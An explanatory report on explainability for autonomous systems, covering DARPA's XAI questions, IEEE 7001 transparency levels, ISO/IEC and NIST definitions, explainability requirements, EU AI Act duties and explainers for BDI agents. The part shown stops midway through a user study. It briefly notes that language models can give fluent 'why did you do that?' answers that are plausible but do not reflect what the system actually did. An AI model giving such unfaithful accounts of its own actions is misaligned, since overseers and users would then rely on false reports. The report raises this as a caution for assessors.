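# What explainability means for autonomous systems: the questions users, experts and operators need answered

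## What it means for an autonomous system to be explainable

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions itself in response to input, with varying degrees of human involvement. Examples include driverless taxis, warehouse robots, drones and language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model plans and takes actions through software tools. Such a system is explainable to the extent that the people who depend on it can get true and usable answers about why it behaves as it does. According to Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde's *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a software agent in a flight simulation produced explanations as early as 1994, and the term "explainable artificial intelligence", or XAI, dates from 2004. Research on explainability has grown quickly since then, as AI models have become harder to understand.

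Suppose a driverless taxi brakes hard although the road ahead is empty. The passenger wants to know why it stopped and whether something is wrong. The safety driver, who sits at the wheel during trials and can take over, wants to know whether it will happen again in the next minute. An engineer wants to know which part of the software caused the braking (for example, through a false detection or a threshold set too low) and what to change. If the car behind hit the taxi, an investigator will want a second-by-second record of the sensor data and the software's decisions. These four people need different explanations. A log line showing that an obstacle score crossed its threshold by 0.01 can help the engineer but not the passenger. A spoken message that there was "something ahead" may calm the passenger, but it is no use to the investigator and may be false.

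The example is invented, but *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar real one. The driving system of a robotaxi fleet learned to brake unnecessarily hard near bicyclists, which raised the risk of rear-end collisions.

### From DARPA's six questions to four

In August 2016, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) briefed prospective bidders on a programme in explainable AI. The briefing, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), listed six questions that a user would want to ask a system. "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" are about the system's reasons. "When do you succeed?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" are about its reliability. The last question, "How do I correct an error?", is about repair.

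DARPA designed its explainable AI programme for end users who depend on a system's decisions or actions in their work. It aimed to help them understand the system, trust it appropriately and manage it effectively. According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, the four-year programme began in May 2017 with eleven teams building explainable learning systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. Six of the eleven worked on autonomy, and the other five worked only on helping analysts sift data. DARPA expected the teams to use three technical strategies: altering deep neural networks so that they learn features people can recognise, using models with a readable structure from the start, or experimenting on a finished model from outside to infer a simpler, approximate one. The programme was based on the belief that the most accurate methods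 tend to be the least explainable. Gunning and Aha illustrate this belief with a chart they call notional, so it should not count as evidence of how steep the trade-off is.

Correction got less attention than the other questions. Gunning put "(perhaps)" after it in the list of aims, and it earned extra credit in the evaluation plan. In his picture of the finished system, the user's question "How do I correct an error?" becomes the statement "I know why you erred", but a safety driver can know that a shadow set off the brakes and still have no way to prevent it from happening again. The plan did include a test of whether users could predict how to intervene.

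End users seldom ask which parameters dominate the behaviour, and the question is absent from DARPA's list. A parameter in this sense is anything with a value that a person could set or that conditions could change: a detection threshold, a weight in the route planner's cost function, the vehicle's speed, the amount of rain. Engineers and certifiers need to know which of these matter before they can decide what to adjust and what to test. With that addition the questions come down to four:

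- why the system acted as it did;
- when its behaviour can be trusted;
- which parameters dominate that behaviour;
- how to intervene after a fault.

More trust in an autonomous system is not always better. Calibration means that a system's stated confidence matches its actual success rate and, by extension, that a person's trust matches the system's reliability. Someone who accepts a wrong output, or leaves a failing system in charge, is over-relying on it. An explanation does harm if it increases people's trust regardless of how well the system works.

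### Competing definitions

Standards bodies have tried to define the terms, but they disagree. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft of what became IEEE 7001, the transparency standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information to a stakeholder, meaning anyone who needs answers about the system. The information may come from the system or from its designers, so a manual or a record of development decisions can count. It must not be false or deceptive, must bear on the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and must reach the stakeholder in a meaningful form and at a suitable level of abstraction.

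The IEEE draft defines explainability more narrowly, as the extent to which the system's "internal state and decision-making processes" are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders". Explainability is therefore the part of transparency that is open to lay people. It covers explanations for the taxi's passenger, but the log an investigator reads comes under transparency, for which the standard sets separate requirements for each of five groups. This distinction is useful in practice because a manufacturer cannot satisfy the passenger by publishing the log. But the definition excludes an engineer's question "why did it do that?", which most researchers would count as a question about explainability.

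By contrast, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) chose "explainability" as an umbrella term because people were using "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" inconsistently for the same methods. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (ISO/IEC, September 2025) defines an AI system as explainable if it lets a particular group of people, expert or lay, understand "the reasons for the system's behaviour". An earlier ISO definition, as restated by the technology industry association ITI (2022), was about a system expressing the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. That wording is closer to the question of dominant parameters. It also came with the useful caution that answering "why" does not mean arguing that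 the decision was the best one.

The weak point of the ISO/IEC definition is the word "reasons", because the March 2025 draft allows two kinds. A rationale is the information on which the system actually based its decision. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not it affected the process. "There is a school nearby, and cars should slow down near schools" could justify the taxi's braking even if a shadow on the road caused it. Under the draft, an understandable statement of either kind is an explanation. The IEEE draft is stricter, because information that misleads about the causes fails its honesty test. ISO/IEC's notion of transparency is also looser. It requires that appropriate information reach the relevant stakeholders, but this information may cover performance, limitations or design choices without explaining why a particular action occurred.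 A separate standard from ISO (2025) classifies the kinds of information that such transparency can involve.

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the subject differently again. Transparency covers what happened, explainability covers how the system reached its decision, and interpretability covers why, and what the output means to the user. By these definitions, the passenger's question is about interpretability. NIST is now revising the framework, so contracts that use these terms should cite the version.

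Even "autonomous" has more than one meaning. The IEEE draft covers any system that can make decisions itself, including chatbots and loan recommenders. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) uses the word only for systems that can change their own intended domain of use or goal without outside intervention, control or oversight. By that definition, a robotaxi that drives where its passengers ask, within a district its maker has mapped, would be automated rather than autonomous. ISO/IEC lists March 2027 as the publication date for an amendment on generative AI.

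A 2021 definition by Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, quoted on the software-architecture site arc42, makes explicit what all these versions leave partly implicit. A system is explainable with respect to some aspect of it, for some addressee, in some context, if there is an explainer whose information enables that addressee to understand that aspect in that context. The explainer need not be the system itself, and the claim that a system is explainable is incomplete until the aspect, addressee and context are specified.

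This report defines explainability as the extent to which people, expert or not, can get true and usable answers about why a system behaves as it does. The definition follows ISO/IEC in its breadth and IEEE in requiring that the answers be true. The report also uses "transparency" as IEEE defines it and "autonomous" in IEEE's broad sense.

### How an explanation works

Most why-questions involve an unstated comparison. Rachum and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Peter Lipton and the computer scientist Tim Miller, give the example of a person who asks why their barn caught fire. "Because there was oxygen in it" is true but doesn't help, since the neighbouring barns also had oxygen and did not burn. The question is contrastive, with the form "why this and not that?" The event that happened is the fact, and the alternative that did not happen is the foil. Under Lipton's Difference Condition,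 a good answer must cite a cause that is present in the history of the fact and absent from the history of the foil. A cigarette that someone threw into the hay meets this condition.

Which cause an explanation should mention depends on the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind. A passenger and an engineer may both ask why a driverless taxi braked. If the passenger means "why did it brake instead of driving on?", the answer is that the detector reported an obstacle. If the engineer means "why did it brake hard instead of slowing gently?", that answer fails, because the taxi would have slowed for an obstacle in either case. The engineer needs to know that the distance estimate put the obstacle too near for gentle braking. An explanation facility that cannot find out the foil will often give a correct cause that doesn't answer the question the person meant.

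A counterfactual states what the system would have done had some condition been different, for example that the taxi would have driven on without the detector's report. Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, trace the idea to David Hume and David Lewis, for whom one event causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first. Engineers like counterfactuals because they can test them, in this case by replaying the drive with the report removed. Counterfactuals have a well-known difficulty with backup causes. If the camera and the radar each reported a phantom obstacle, the taxi would still brake with either report alone removed, so by this test neither report was a cause. This difficulty matters in practice because autonomous vehicles carry redundant sensors by design.

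What counts as a useful answer also depends on what the listener already believes. A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do next. Dominik and Drechsler describe a framework that puts this in symbols. Let M be the addressee's model of the system, B their beliefs about the situation, and T the puzzling phenomenon. They need an explanation when T does not follow from M and B. An explanation is some further information X such that

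M, B + X ⊨ T,

where "⊨" means that T now follows. Sometimes X has to overwrite a belief instead of adding one. The passenger believes that the software registered a clear road; the explanation replaces this with "the detector reported an obstacle", and the braking makes sense. This accounts well for why the same sentence enlightens one person and bores another. It does not by itself secure truth, however. A false X can make T follow in the passenger's head just as well as a true one, so everything rests on how accurate the explainer's own model is.

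An explanation is faithful if it names what actually caused the behaviour, and it can be plausible without being faithful. The risk of confusing the two depends partly on how the explanation is produced. In a built-in explanation, the decision procedure is itself readable, as with a short list of rules, so the reasons given are the steps the system took. A post-hoc explanation is produced after the decision, by a method that played no part in making it. The third DARPA strategy, inferring a simpler model by experiment, is post-hoc, and Gunning and Aha call the result approximate. The simpler model can match the original on most roads but differ from it on the one where the taxi braked.

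People usually turn to post-hoc methods when they face a black box, a component whose inputs and outputs they can observe but whose inner workings they cannot follow. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft distinguishes two kinds of black box, closed and opaque. A closed box gives access only to its outputs, like a supplier's vision module behind a software interface, and better contract terms can open it. An opaque box has no structure that people can understand, so better contract terms do little to help. A network with millions of parameters, for example, is opaque even to someone who has access to all of them.

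Sources disagree on whether disclosing a system's internal processes counts as explaining it. ISO/IEC includes methods that let people form their own interpretation, but Beyer and colleagues hold that disclosure alone is not explanation, because it leaves the user to work out what the information means. They also describe an unavoidable trade-off between completeness and comprehensibility. Few people could absorb a full report of the system's behaviour, but a comprehensible explanation must simplify, which makes it slightly inaccurate. A simplified explanation usually serves a safety driver better, while an investigator may well prefer a complete one.

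### What one can ask to have explained

Much of the technical work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy by trial and reward. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each situation, and in practice it is often a neural network. The notation π(a | s) means the probability of taking action a in state s. Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys of this literature and sorted the methods by what each one tries to explain. They found five targets and argued for a sixth, recurring behaviour. The table applies all six to the taxi.

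| Target | Example question | Papers in the pooled surveys |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Why did the taxi brake at this moment? | 105 |
| One run | Which moments of this trip led to the collision? | 11 |
| A recurring behaviour | Why does the taxi keep braking hard on clear roads? | none |
| The whole policy | How does the taxi choose its speed in general? | 192 |
| The goal | What is the driving software optimising? | 3 |
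| The learning process | Why did training produce a policy that brakes so often? | 17 |

A local explanation covers one decision, and a global explanation covers how the system typically works. Operators complain about recurring behaviour, which falls between the two. Rachum and colleagues describe a music service that plays the same song, *The Final Countdown*, in response to a tenth of all requests. Each choice looks harmless by itself, so a local explanation has nothing to explain, and a global explanation would make the fault hard to find among everything the service does well.

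Rachum and colleagues propose measuring the behaviour with a number. A behaviour measure m assigns each policy a value that is higher the more strongly the policy shows the behaviour. For the taxi, one could collect a fixed set D of sensor observations from clear roads and define m(π) as the average, over D, of the probability that π brakes hard. The question "Why does it keep doing that?" then becomes "Why is m(π) high?" When m is differentiable, one can trace how it depends on the policy's parameters and, through them, on the training that set them. Because m depends only on what the policy tends to do, one can compute it without waiting for a crash. However, someone still has to choose D, and if D leaves out the shadows that make the taxi brake, m(π) will be low despite the problem. Rachum and colleagues also provide a driving simulator and suggest how to adapt three existing methods,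 but they do not build an explanation method of their own.

### Why acting systems are harder to explain than classifiers

A classifier takes an input and returns a label, and a person asking about the label can look at the same input. Much changes when the system acts, as DARPA's two test areas show. In the data task, an analyst received recommendations and decided which to pursue. In the autonomy task, an operator reviewed what a simulated drone had done and decided which future missions to give it, so the operator had to judge a whole series of actions and predict from them how it would behave on new missions.

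The decisions in that course depend on one another. A reinforcement learner learns to maximize the return, the sum of present and later rewards, rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, where γ is a discount factor that makes distant rewards count for less. The taxi may therefore brake now because its policy has learned to avoid a collision several steps ahead that no bystander can see. The taxi's earlier choices also helped create the situation. If it had taken the curve more slowly, the shadow might never have fallen across the camera at that angle. An accurate explanation of the single moment can therefore leave out the earlier decision that mattered.

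An autonomous car has sensors, a detector, a planner and a controller, and a fault in any of them, or in the way they interact, can look the same to a passenger. The policy acts on an observation, which can differ from the actual state of the world. If the car brakes on an empty road because the observation contains an obstacle, the planner may have worked correctly, and even a perfect explanation of the planner would lead the engineer to look for the fault in the wrong component. Gunning allowed for this by letting explanations in the autonomy task cover planning and control modules as well as the learned policy, though he wanted them to address high-level decisions and not motor control. Beyer and colleagues limit XAI to giving insight into an AI model, whereas the user of a technical system needs an account of what the whole system did, which may or may not involve examining the model's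 internals.

Time is the other constraint. An analyst can study a recommendation for as long as the job permits, but a safety driver must decide while the car is moving whether to take the wheel. DARPA's autonomy task avoided this problem by giving the explanation in an after-action review. Winfield and colleagues want both explanations of the present moment, given on request, and traceability for past events. Beyer and colleagues describe an ideal system that detects when something has happened that the user will want explained, and produces an explanation suited to that user. They reviewed 105 publications on such systems and found that most approaches remain conceptual, with few practical implementations.

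## Establishing who needs answers and which ones

To build a system that explains itself to each of its users, engineers must first find out who those users are and what they will ask. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) argue that engineers should design explainability in from the start, as they do safety and security. They call statements of what a system must explain and how "explainability requirements". To write one, a team lists the stakeholders and collects their questions. The team then decides how detailed each answer should be, what form it should take and when it should arrive, and records which answers it has chosen not to provide.

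### From a list of people to a written requirement

The list should include more than the people who will operate the system. Luckcuck and colleagues want representative samples of every group whose trust depends on explanations, and they suggest starting from a model of stakeholder roles published by Tomsett and colleagues in 2018. The model distinguishes the people who create a system, operate it, act on its output, are affected by its decisions, supply its training data or examine it. For example, the driverless taxi's decisions affect a pedestrian it nearly hits, but a team that starts from its customer list will miss her because she has never used the taxi.

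When people are asked directly what they want explained, they tend to give answers that reflect well on them, at least where ethics is involved. Luckcuck and colleagues describe one way around this, which is to show people short scenarios and ask what they would want to know in each. They also report a study in which future users helped design a socially assistive robot and accepted it more readily afterwards, although people can accept a robot without understanding it.

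Each question then needs a testable answer. For the taxi, a requirement might be that within two seconds of any hard braking, the dashboard shows the safety driver which object the software reacted to and whether the software still detects it. This specifies the person, the triggering event, the content, the form and the deadline, whereas a requirement that the taxi "be explainable to its driver" specifies only the person.

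There is little evidence on which form of explanation works best. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two user studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mentioned the behaviour's goal. The larger study's researchers suspected that these explanations may have been preferred because they were longer and more detailed.

The record of omitted answers should give the reason for each omission. Without it, an investigator who finds no log of why the taxi braked cannot tell whether the manufacturer judged the log unnecessary or forgot it. Engineers who later replace a simple obstacle detector with a learned one also need to know that the decision to omit the log depended on the simple detector.

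### What people ask

In an early study, *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2009), Brian Lim and Anind Dey showed people scenarios involving four applications that sense their surroundings and act without instructions, and studied what information people wanted and under what circumstances. Seven types of question from this line of work are still in use: what information the system uses, how it works in general, why it did something, why it did not do something else, what it would do if conditions changed, how certain it is, and how to make it behave differently. A safety driver most needs answers to the last two.

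Liao, Gruen and Miller, in *Questioning the AI* (2020), compiled the XAI Question Bank, a checklist for designers. They drafted questions from existing explanation methods and then interviewed twenty designers of AI products, who added questions their users asked. The bank covers how often the system makes mistakes, in which situations it is likely to be wrong, what data it learned from, and what would have to change to get a different result. It is a good starting point for a team with no users yet. However, the designers were speaking for their users. Many of the questions also concern single predictions, so the bank is less helpful for explaining a robot's whole course of action.

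For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), Wachowiak and colleagues showed 100 people videos and written descriptions of robots doing household tasks and asked what they would want to ask the robot. They gathered 1,893 questions and sorted them into 12 categories. The largest categories were questions about the details of how the robot carried out the task (22.5%), what it could do (12.7%) and how well it performed (11.3%). Participants less often asked how the robot would handle a difficult situation or make sure it behaved correctly, but ranked these questions as the most important for a robot to be able to answer. Novices were more likely than experienced users to ask for simple facts, such as what the robot had just done.

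A team that answers only the most common questions would therefore leave out those that users value most, so it should ask users to rank questions by importance as well as count how often each is asked. However, these participants were watching videos with nothing at stake, and someone whose robot has just dropped a pan of hot oil may ask different questions.

Data from dangerous workplaces are scarcer. In earlier work, members of Luckcuck's team presented scenarios to 16 stakeholders in the nuclear industry, asked what information they would want, and compared their answers with how people explain things to one another. Sixteen people can reveal kinds of question a designer would not have thought of, but they are too few to show which kinds are most common.

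For such settings, Luckcuck and colleagues propose supporting two forms of question. An operator asks about past action: "Why did you go to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B?" An inspector asks about future inaction: "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" In their example, a rover patrolling a nuclear waste store tells the inspector that the waypoint is closer to a storage drum than the rover is allowed to go. This lets the inspector check a safety rule without sending the rover near a drum. The two forms suit a regulator well but would leave many of the household questions unanswered, and Luckcuck and colleagues accept that a particular system may need more.

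### The groups and levels of IEEE 7001

Once a team has collected questions, it still has to decide how much explanation to provide and describe that level in terms a buyer or regulator can compare. The IEEE transparency standard offers a scale for this. As Winfield and colleagues describe the draft, it recognises five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public including bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The first two groups are non-expert. Designers, builders and operating companies are meant to apply the standard, so they do not count among its beneficiaries. A team that copies the five groups as its stakeholder list will therefore leave out the engineer who has to find out why the taxi braked.

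For each group the scale runs from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5, the maximum achievable. Each level requires a particular property, and the assessor decides only whether the system demonstrably has it. The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed system of the time would already offer or could easily add. Higher levels are progressively harder to meet, and some required more than anyone could yet build. The table paraphrases the levels for two of the groups, as they apply to robots.

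| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that answers in text or speech | A log in an open or industry-standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
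| 4 | A "what would you do if …?" function | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also has everything in levels 1 to 3. The end users' levels are not cumulative, so a robot with a "why did you just do that?" function reaches level 3 even without a manual, and a specification has to list every user level it requires, for example "1, 2".

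In 2021, user levels 3 and 4 were beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can now produce a fluent reply to the question at either level, so a robot can much more easily appear to meet them. The draft still requires honest replies, so an assessor should check them against what the robot did.

Winfield and colleagues describe two ways to use the scale. A System Transparency Assessment rates an existing system, and a System Transparency Specification sets targets for one still in design. They illustrate the assessment with RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras in its eyes and a chatbot running on remote servers. RoboTED had first undergone an ethical risk assessment, a structured search for ways the toy could harm people. The risks identified included that a child might come to believe the toy cares for them, and that nobody could investigate an accident because the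 toy kept no log. With a data recorder added, RoboTED rates levels 1 and 2 for users, 1 for the public, and 2 for each of the three expert groups.

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group. A toy that came with only a printed manual would comply, so Winfield and colleagues call the bare statement that a system "is compliant" misleading. A buyer should ask what level the system reaches for each group and what evidence supports that rating.

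The final standard, IEEE 7001-2021, may differ from the draft in its details. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* confirms the published version's five stakeholder categories and the five levels in each, but does not define the levels. Anyone who writes a level into a contract should take its wording from the standard itself.

### A cleaning robot for hospitals

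Winfield and colleagues' example of a specification concerns nextVac, a fictional maker of household vacuum robots that wants to sell to hospitals, clinics and care homes. The company visits such places and discusses cleaning needs with healthcare staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. It then drafts its transparency targets and an initial product specification, carries out an ethical risk assessment, and repeats the process until the product is feasible and deals with the risks. The outline comes to this:

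| Group | Levels | What nextVac would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 2 | A manual on use and maintenance, and an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1, 2 | An obviously mechanical design, lights and sounds that show what the robot is doing, visible cues to where its sensors are, and public information on what it stores |
| Certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, descriptions of the system and its validation, and a simulation of the robot |
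| Investigators | 3 | A log that includes high-level decisions but no personal data |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | A quality-management certificate, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and audit trails for all three |

As Winfield and colleagues recommend, the company justifies why a higher level is unnecessary. Users do not get the two question-answering functions because lights and sounds are enough to indicate the robot's few behaviours. Investigators do not get logged reasons or visualisation tools because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.

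The reasons are sound for a simple machine. If the robot follows a short list of published rules, an investigator who knows its sensor readings and decisions can work out why it made those decisions. But the reasons would no longer hold if nextVac fitted a learned obstacle detector, even one that never changed after leaving the factory. The robot would still have only a few behaviours, but the log might show that it stopped beside a bed without showing how the detector had classified the bed.

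The example also has gaps. The company consults no patients or visitors, though they will meet the robot in the corridors. Its target for investigators depends on a standard log format, and Winfield and colleagues note elsewhere that no such standard existed for robots in general.

### What the law requires

IEEE 7001 is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act will make some explanations compulsory. Most of the relevant duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, or on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. These duties concern "high-risk" systems, which are of two kinds. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as employment, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists product laws, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by those laws or a safety component of one.

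| Provision | Who receives the information | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13, transparency | Deployer | Provider | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 14, human oversight | The person overseeing the system | Provider, partly through measures the deployer carries out | As for Article 13 |
| Article 86, right to explanation | A person affected by a decision | Deployer | 2 August 2026, perhaps without effect until December 2027 |

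Articles 13 and 14 set out what an operator can expect. Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that the deployer can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply comprehensible instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its technical means of explaining its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people in charge understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Neither article requires the system to answer "why did you just do that?", so a provider could meet both with good instructions, a display that people can interpret and a stop button.

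The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to the dates in the table, partly because the technical standards for complying with them were late. Only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, when European Parliament Research last updated its briefing *AI Act* (2025). Providers therefore still have no harmonised standard that spells out what Article 13 requires. Under the amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

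Article 86 gives people outside the deploying organisation a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then owes them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision. For example, if a language-model agent ranks job applicants and the employer rejects those at the bottom, a rejected applicant could ask how the ranking contributed and what else counted. The employer has to answer, so when it buys the agent it should make sure that the provider will supply the necessary information.

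It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 was not postponed, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk were, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains. An applicant could argue that Annex III already lists recruitment systems, and an employer could reply that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The deployer's duty to tell people when such a system is involved also starts only then, so until that date many people who might ask for an explanation will not know that they can.

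Even at full strength, the right is narrow. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* notes that it excludes safety components in road traffic management, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It also applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right. For this reason, according to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, it is likely to have limited practical effect beside the equivalent right in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. However, that law mainly covers decisions made by a machine alone, while Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes on a machine's advice. Many decisions about jobs and loans are made this way, so Article 86 may matter more than the contribution suggests.

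None of the three articles applies directly to most robots and vehicles. The omnibus moved machinery into Section B of Annex I, which already contained motor vehicles and civil aviation. Few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in that section. The European Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. If nextVac's robot relied on AI to avoid hitting patients, those rules would probably set the requirements for it. The pedestrian whom the taxi nearly hit has no right to an explanation under Article 86, because Annex III does not list emergency braking in cars.

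Regulators can now demand explanations too, because the omnibus allows the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, to order companies to explain their systems and give it access to them. This power covers many systems in which one company supplies both a general-purpose model and the product built on it, which will include many language-model agents. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes transparency as the main new area of compliance from August 2026. For example, a chatbot must make clear that it is a machine, and IEEE 7001 has a similar requirement at level 1 for the public.

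In aviation the rules are still in draft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that the level of explanation "should be fit for the safety and operational context". Its March 2024 guidance separates what end users such as pilots need during operation from what developers, certifiers and investigators need before or after it. EASA published a proposed third issue of the guidance in June 2026. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications based on the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that a second proposal will link these specifications to existing aviation rules.

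EASA advises authorities to ask applicants how they have handled explanations, alerts, override and training, and whether a person could realistically do what the applicant expects of them when something goes wrong. The explanations are for users, organisations and authorities, so a passenger who wants to know why an aircraft diverted would have to rely on the airline.

### Privacy, emergencies and unread manuals

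Explanations can compromise privacy. Winfield and colleagues note that some of RoboTED's possible explanations would disclose personal information about the child who owns it. The problem is less obvious for nextVac, the hospital robot. Its log must contain no personal data, but the investigators' levels are cumulative, so level 3 includes the level 1 recording of the robot's surroundings, including patients. nextVac would need sensors that cannot identify people, or a way to mask people in the recording, and either could remove detail that an investigator wants.

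Security raises a similar conflict, since secrecy is often a system's first line of defence. An answer to "what would you do if …?" that helps a facilities manager also helps someone who wants to trap or steal the robot. The team can resolve part of the conflict by showing how something is protected without revealing the thing itself. In a medical example from the draft standard, an assessor verifies that patient records are encrypted and visible only to listed providers, without needing to read the records. Where this doesn't resolve the conflict, the team can give different people different answers, which is another reason to list the stakeholders first.

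Explanations also take time to read, so Luckcuck and colleagues suggest giving less detail in an emergency, when the operator could use that time to avert the danger. They warn that too much information can delay an operator's decisions even in normal conditions. The taxi could show a few words on the dashboard as it brakes and give a full account after the trip. The short message needs more care than the long one, because the driver may act on it before anyone can correct it.

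A more basic objection is that a company can satisfy a standard such as IEEE 7001 with documents that nobody understands. The draft asks for information in a meaningful form, but an assessor can confirm that a manual exists without checking whether any cleaner understands it. The working group also disagreed about whether a raw log is enough, because a system that puts the log in context adds its own interpretation of events, which may be wrong.

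In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that a company cannot meet its duty to explain an automated credit decision merely by handing over a complex formula. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. This is a better test than whether a document exists, because it depends on what the reader can do afterwards. A team can write a similar test into its requirements. For nextVac's manual, the test might be that nine out of ten cleaners who have read it can correctly predict what the robot will do when a trolley blocks its way.

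## Answering why the system acted as it did

How well anyone can explain why a system acted as it did depends on how much of its decision process they can inspect. Some systems choose among plans that programmers wrote, and log the reasons for each choice. A route planner keeps no useful record of the plans it rejected, but a user can run it again with a new instruction. A neural network contains only numbers, so researchers vary its inputs, model its behaviour from outside, or rebuild part of it so that some of the numbers represent named concepts.

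### Agents that store their reasons

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses among plans its programmers prepared in advance. Its beliefs are logical statements about itself and its surroundings, its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Luckcuck and colleagues would put such an agent in charge of a robot's high-level decisions and keep neural networks for narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in camera images. They pair the agent with a second component, the Explainer, and send all the robot's information to the pair. Other components may exchange data directly as long as the pair receives a copy.

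In the nuclear waste store example, a rover that should have driven from Waypoint A to Waypoint B goes to Waypoint C instead. The agent converts a sensor reading into the belief that an obstacle lies between A and B, and that belief triggers a change of plan. The Explainer stores the reading, the belief and the new plan, so it can answer the operator's question by tracing the plan back to the reading. It can also show an image of the supposed obstacle. The image is useful because the log cannot confirm that the obstacle was real. If a neural network mistook a stain on the floor for a crate, the log will accurately record the agent's belief that there was a crate.

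When an inspector asks why the rover can't go to Waypoint X, the Explainer does a dry run, because the move never happened and the log has no record of it. It finds the plan that matches the instruction, starts the agent's reasoning on that plan without moving the rover, and notes which condition blocks it, in this case the minimum distance from a storage drum. Existing agents would probably need to be modified to do this. Engineers could run the same tests in a simulator before connecting the software to a rover.

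A refusal in one situation does not prove that the agent would refuse in every other. To prove how an agent behaves across all situations, Luckcuck and colleagues suggest model checking, in which a separate program exhaustively examines the agent's code. They give the example of proving that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. A rover with a wrong map could believe this while far from the goal. Luckcuck and colleagues published the whole design as a proposal in 2022 and left building it to later work.

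### Shorter answers, and whether they help

A complete answer from a log can be long even for a trivial decision. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to get coffee. The agent can get poor free coffee from a kitchen if it has its own staff card or a colleague's, get decent free coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is in, or buy good but expensive coffee from a shop. These options form a tree, with the goal at the top and single actions at the bottom.

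The agent picks up its own card and goes to the kitchen. To explain why it picked up the card, an earlier algorithm by Winikoff and others climbs the tree from that action. On the way it collects the goals the action served, the conditions that made it possible, the options that were unavailable and the options the agent ranked lower. The answer has six parts:

- the agent was trying to get kitchen coffee;
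- it had its own card;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann was not in her office;
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the user asks "why your own card instead of a colleague's?", only two of the explanation's six parts remain: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. The other four would have been the same whichever card it took, so they don't explain the choice. When the user doesn't name an alternative, the algorithm combines the answers for every alternative that was possible at that point. Winikoff tested how much these contrastive answers shorten explanations, using 1,000 randomly generated trees. The typical contrastive answer stopped getting longer even as the full answer grew beyond about ten parts.

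Winikoff then recruited people online and gave each of them full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. They read three scenarios about a robot that makes pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Of the 161 people who responded, 30 failed at least one attention check and another 27 gave inconsistent answers about how much they trusted the systems, which left 104.

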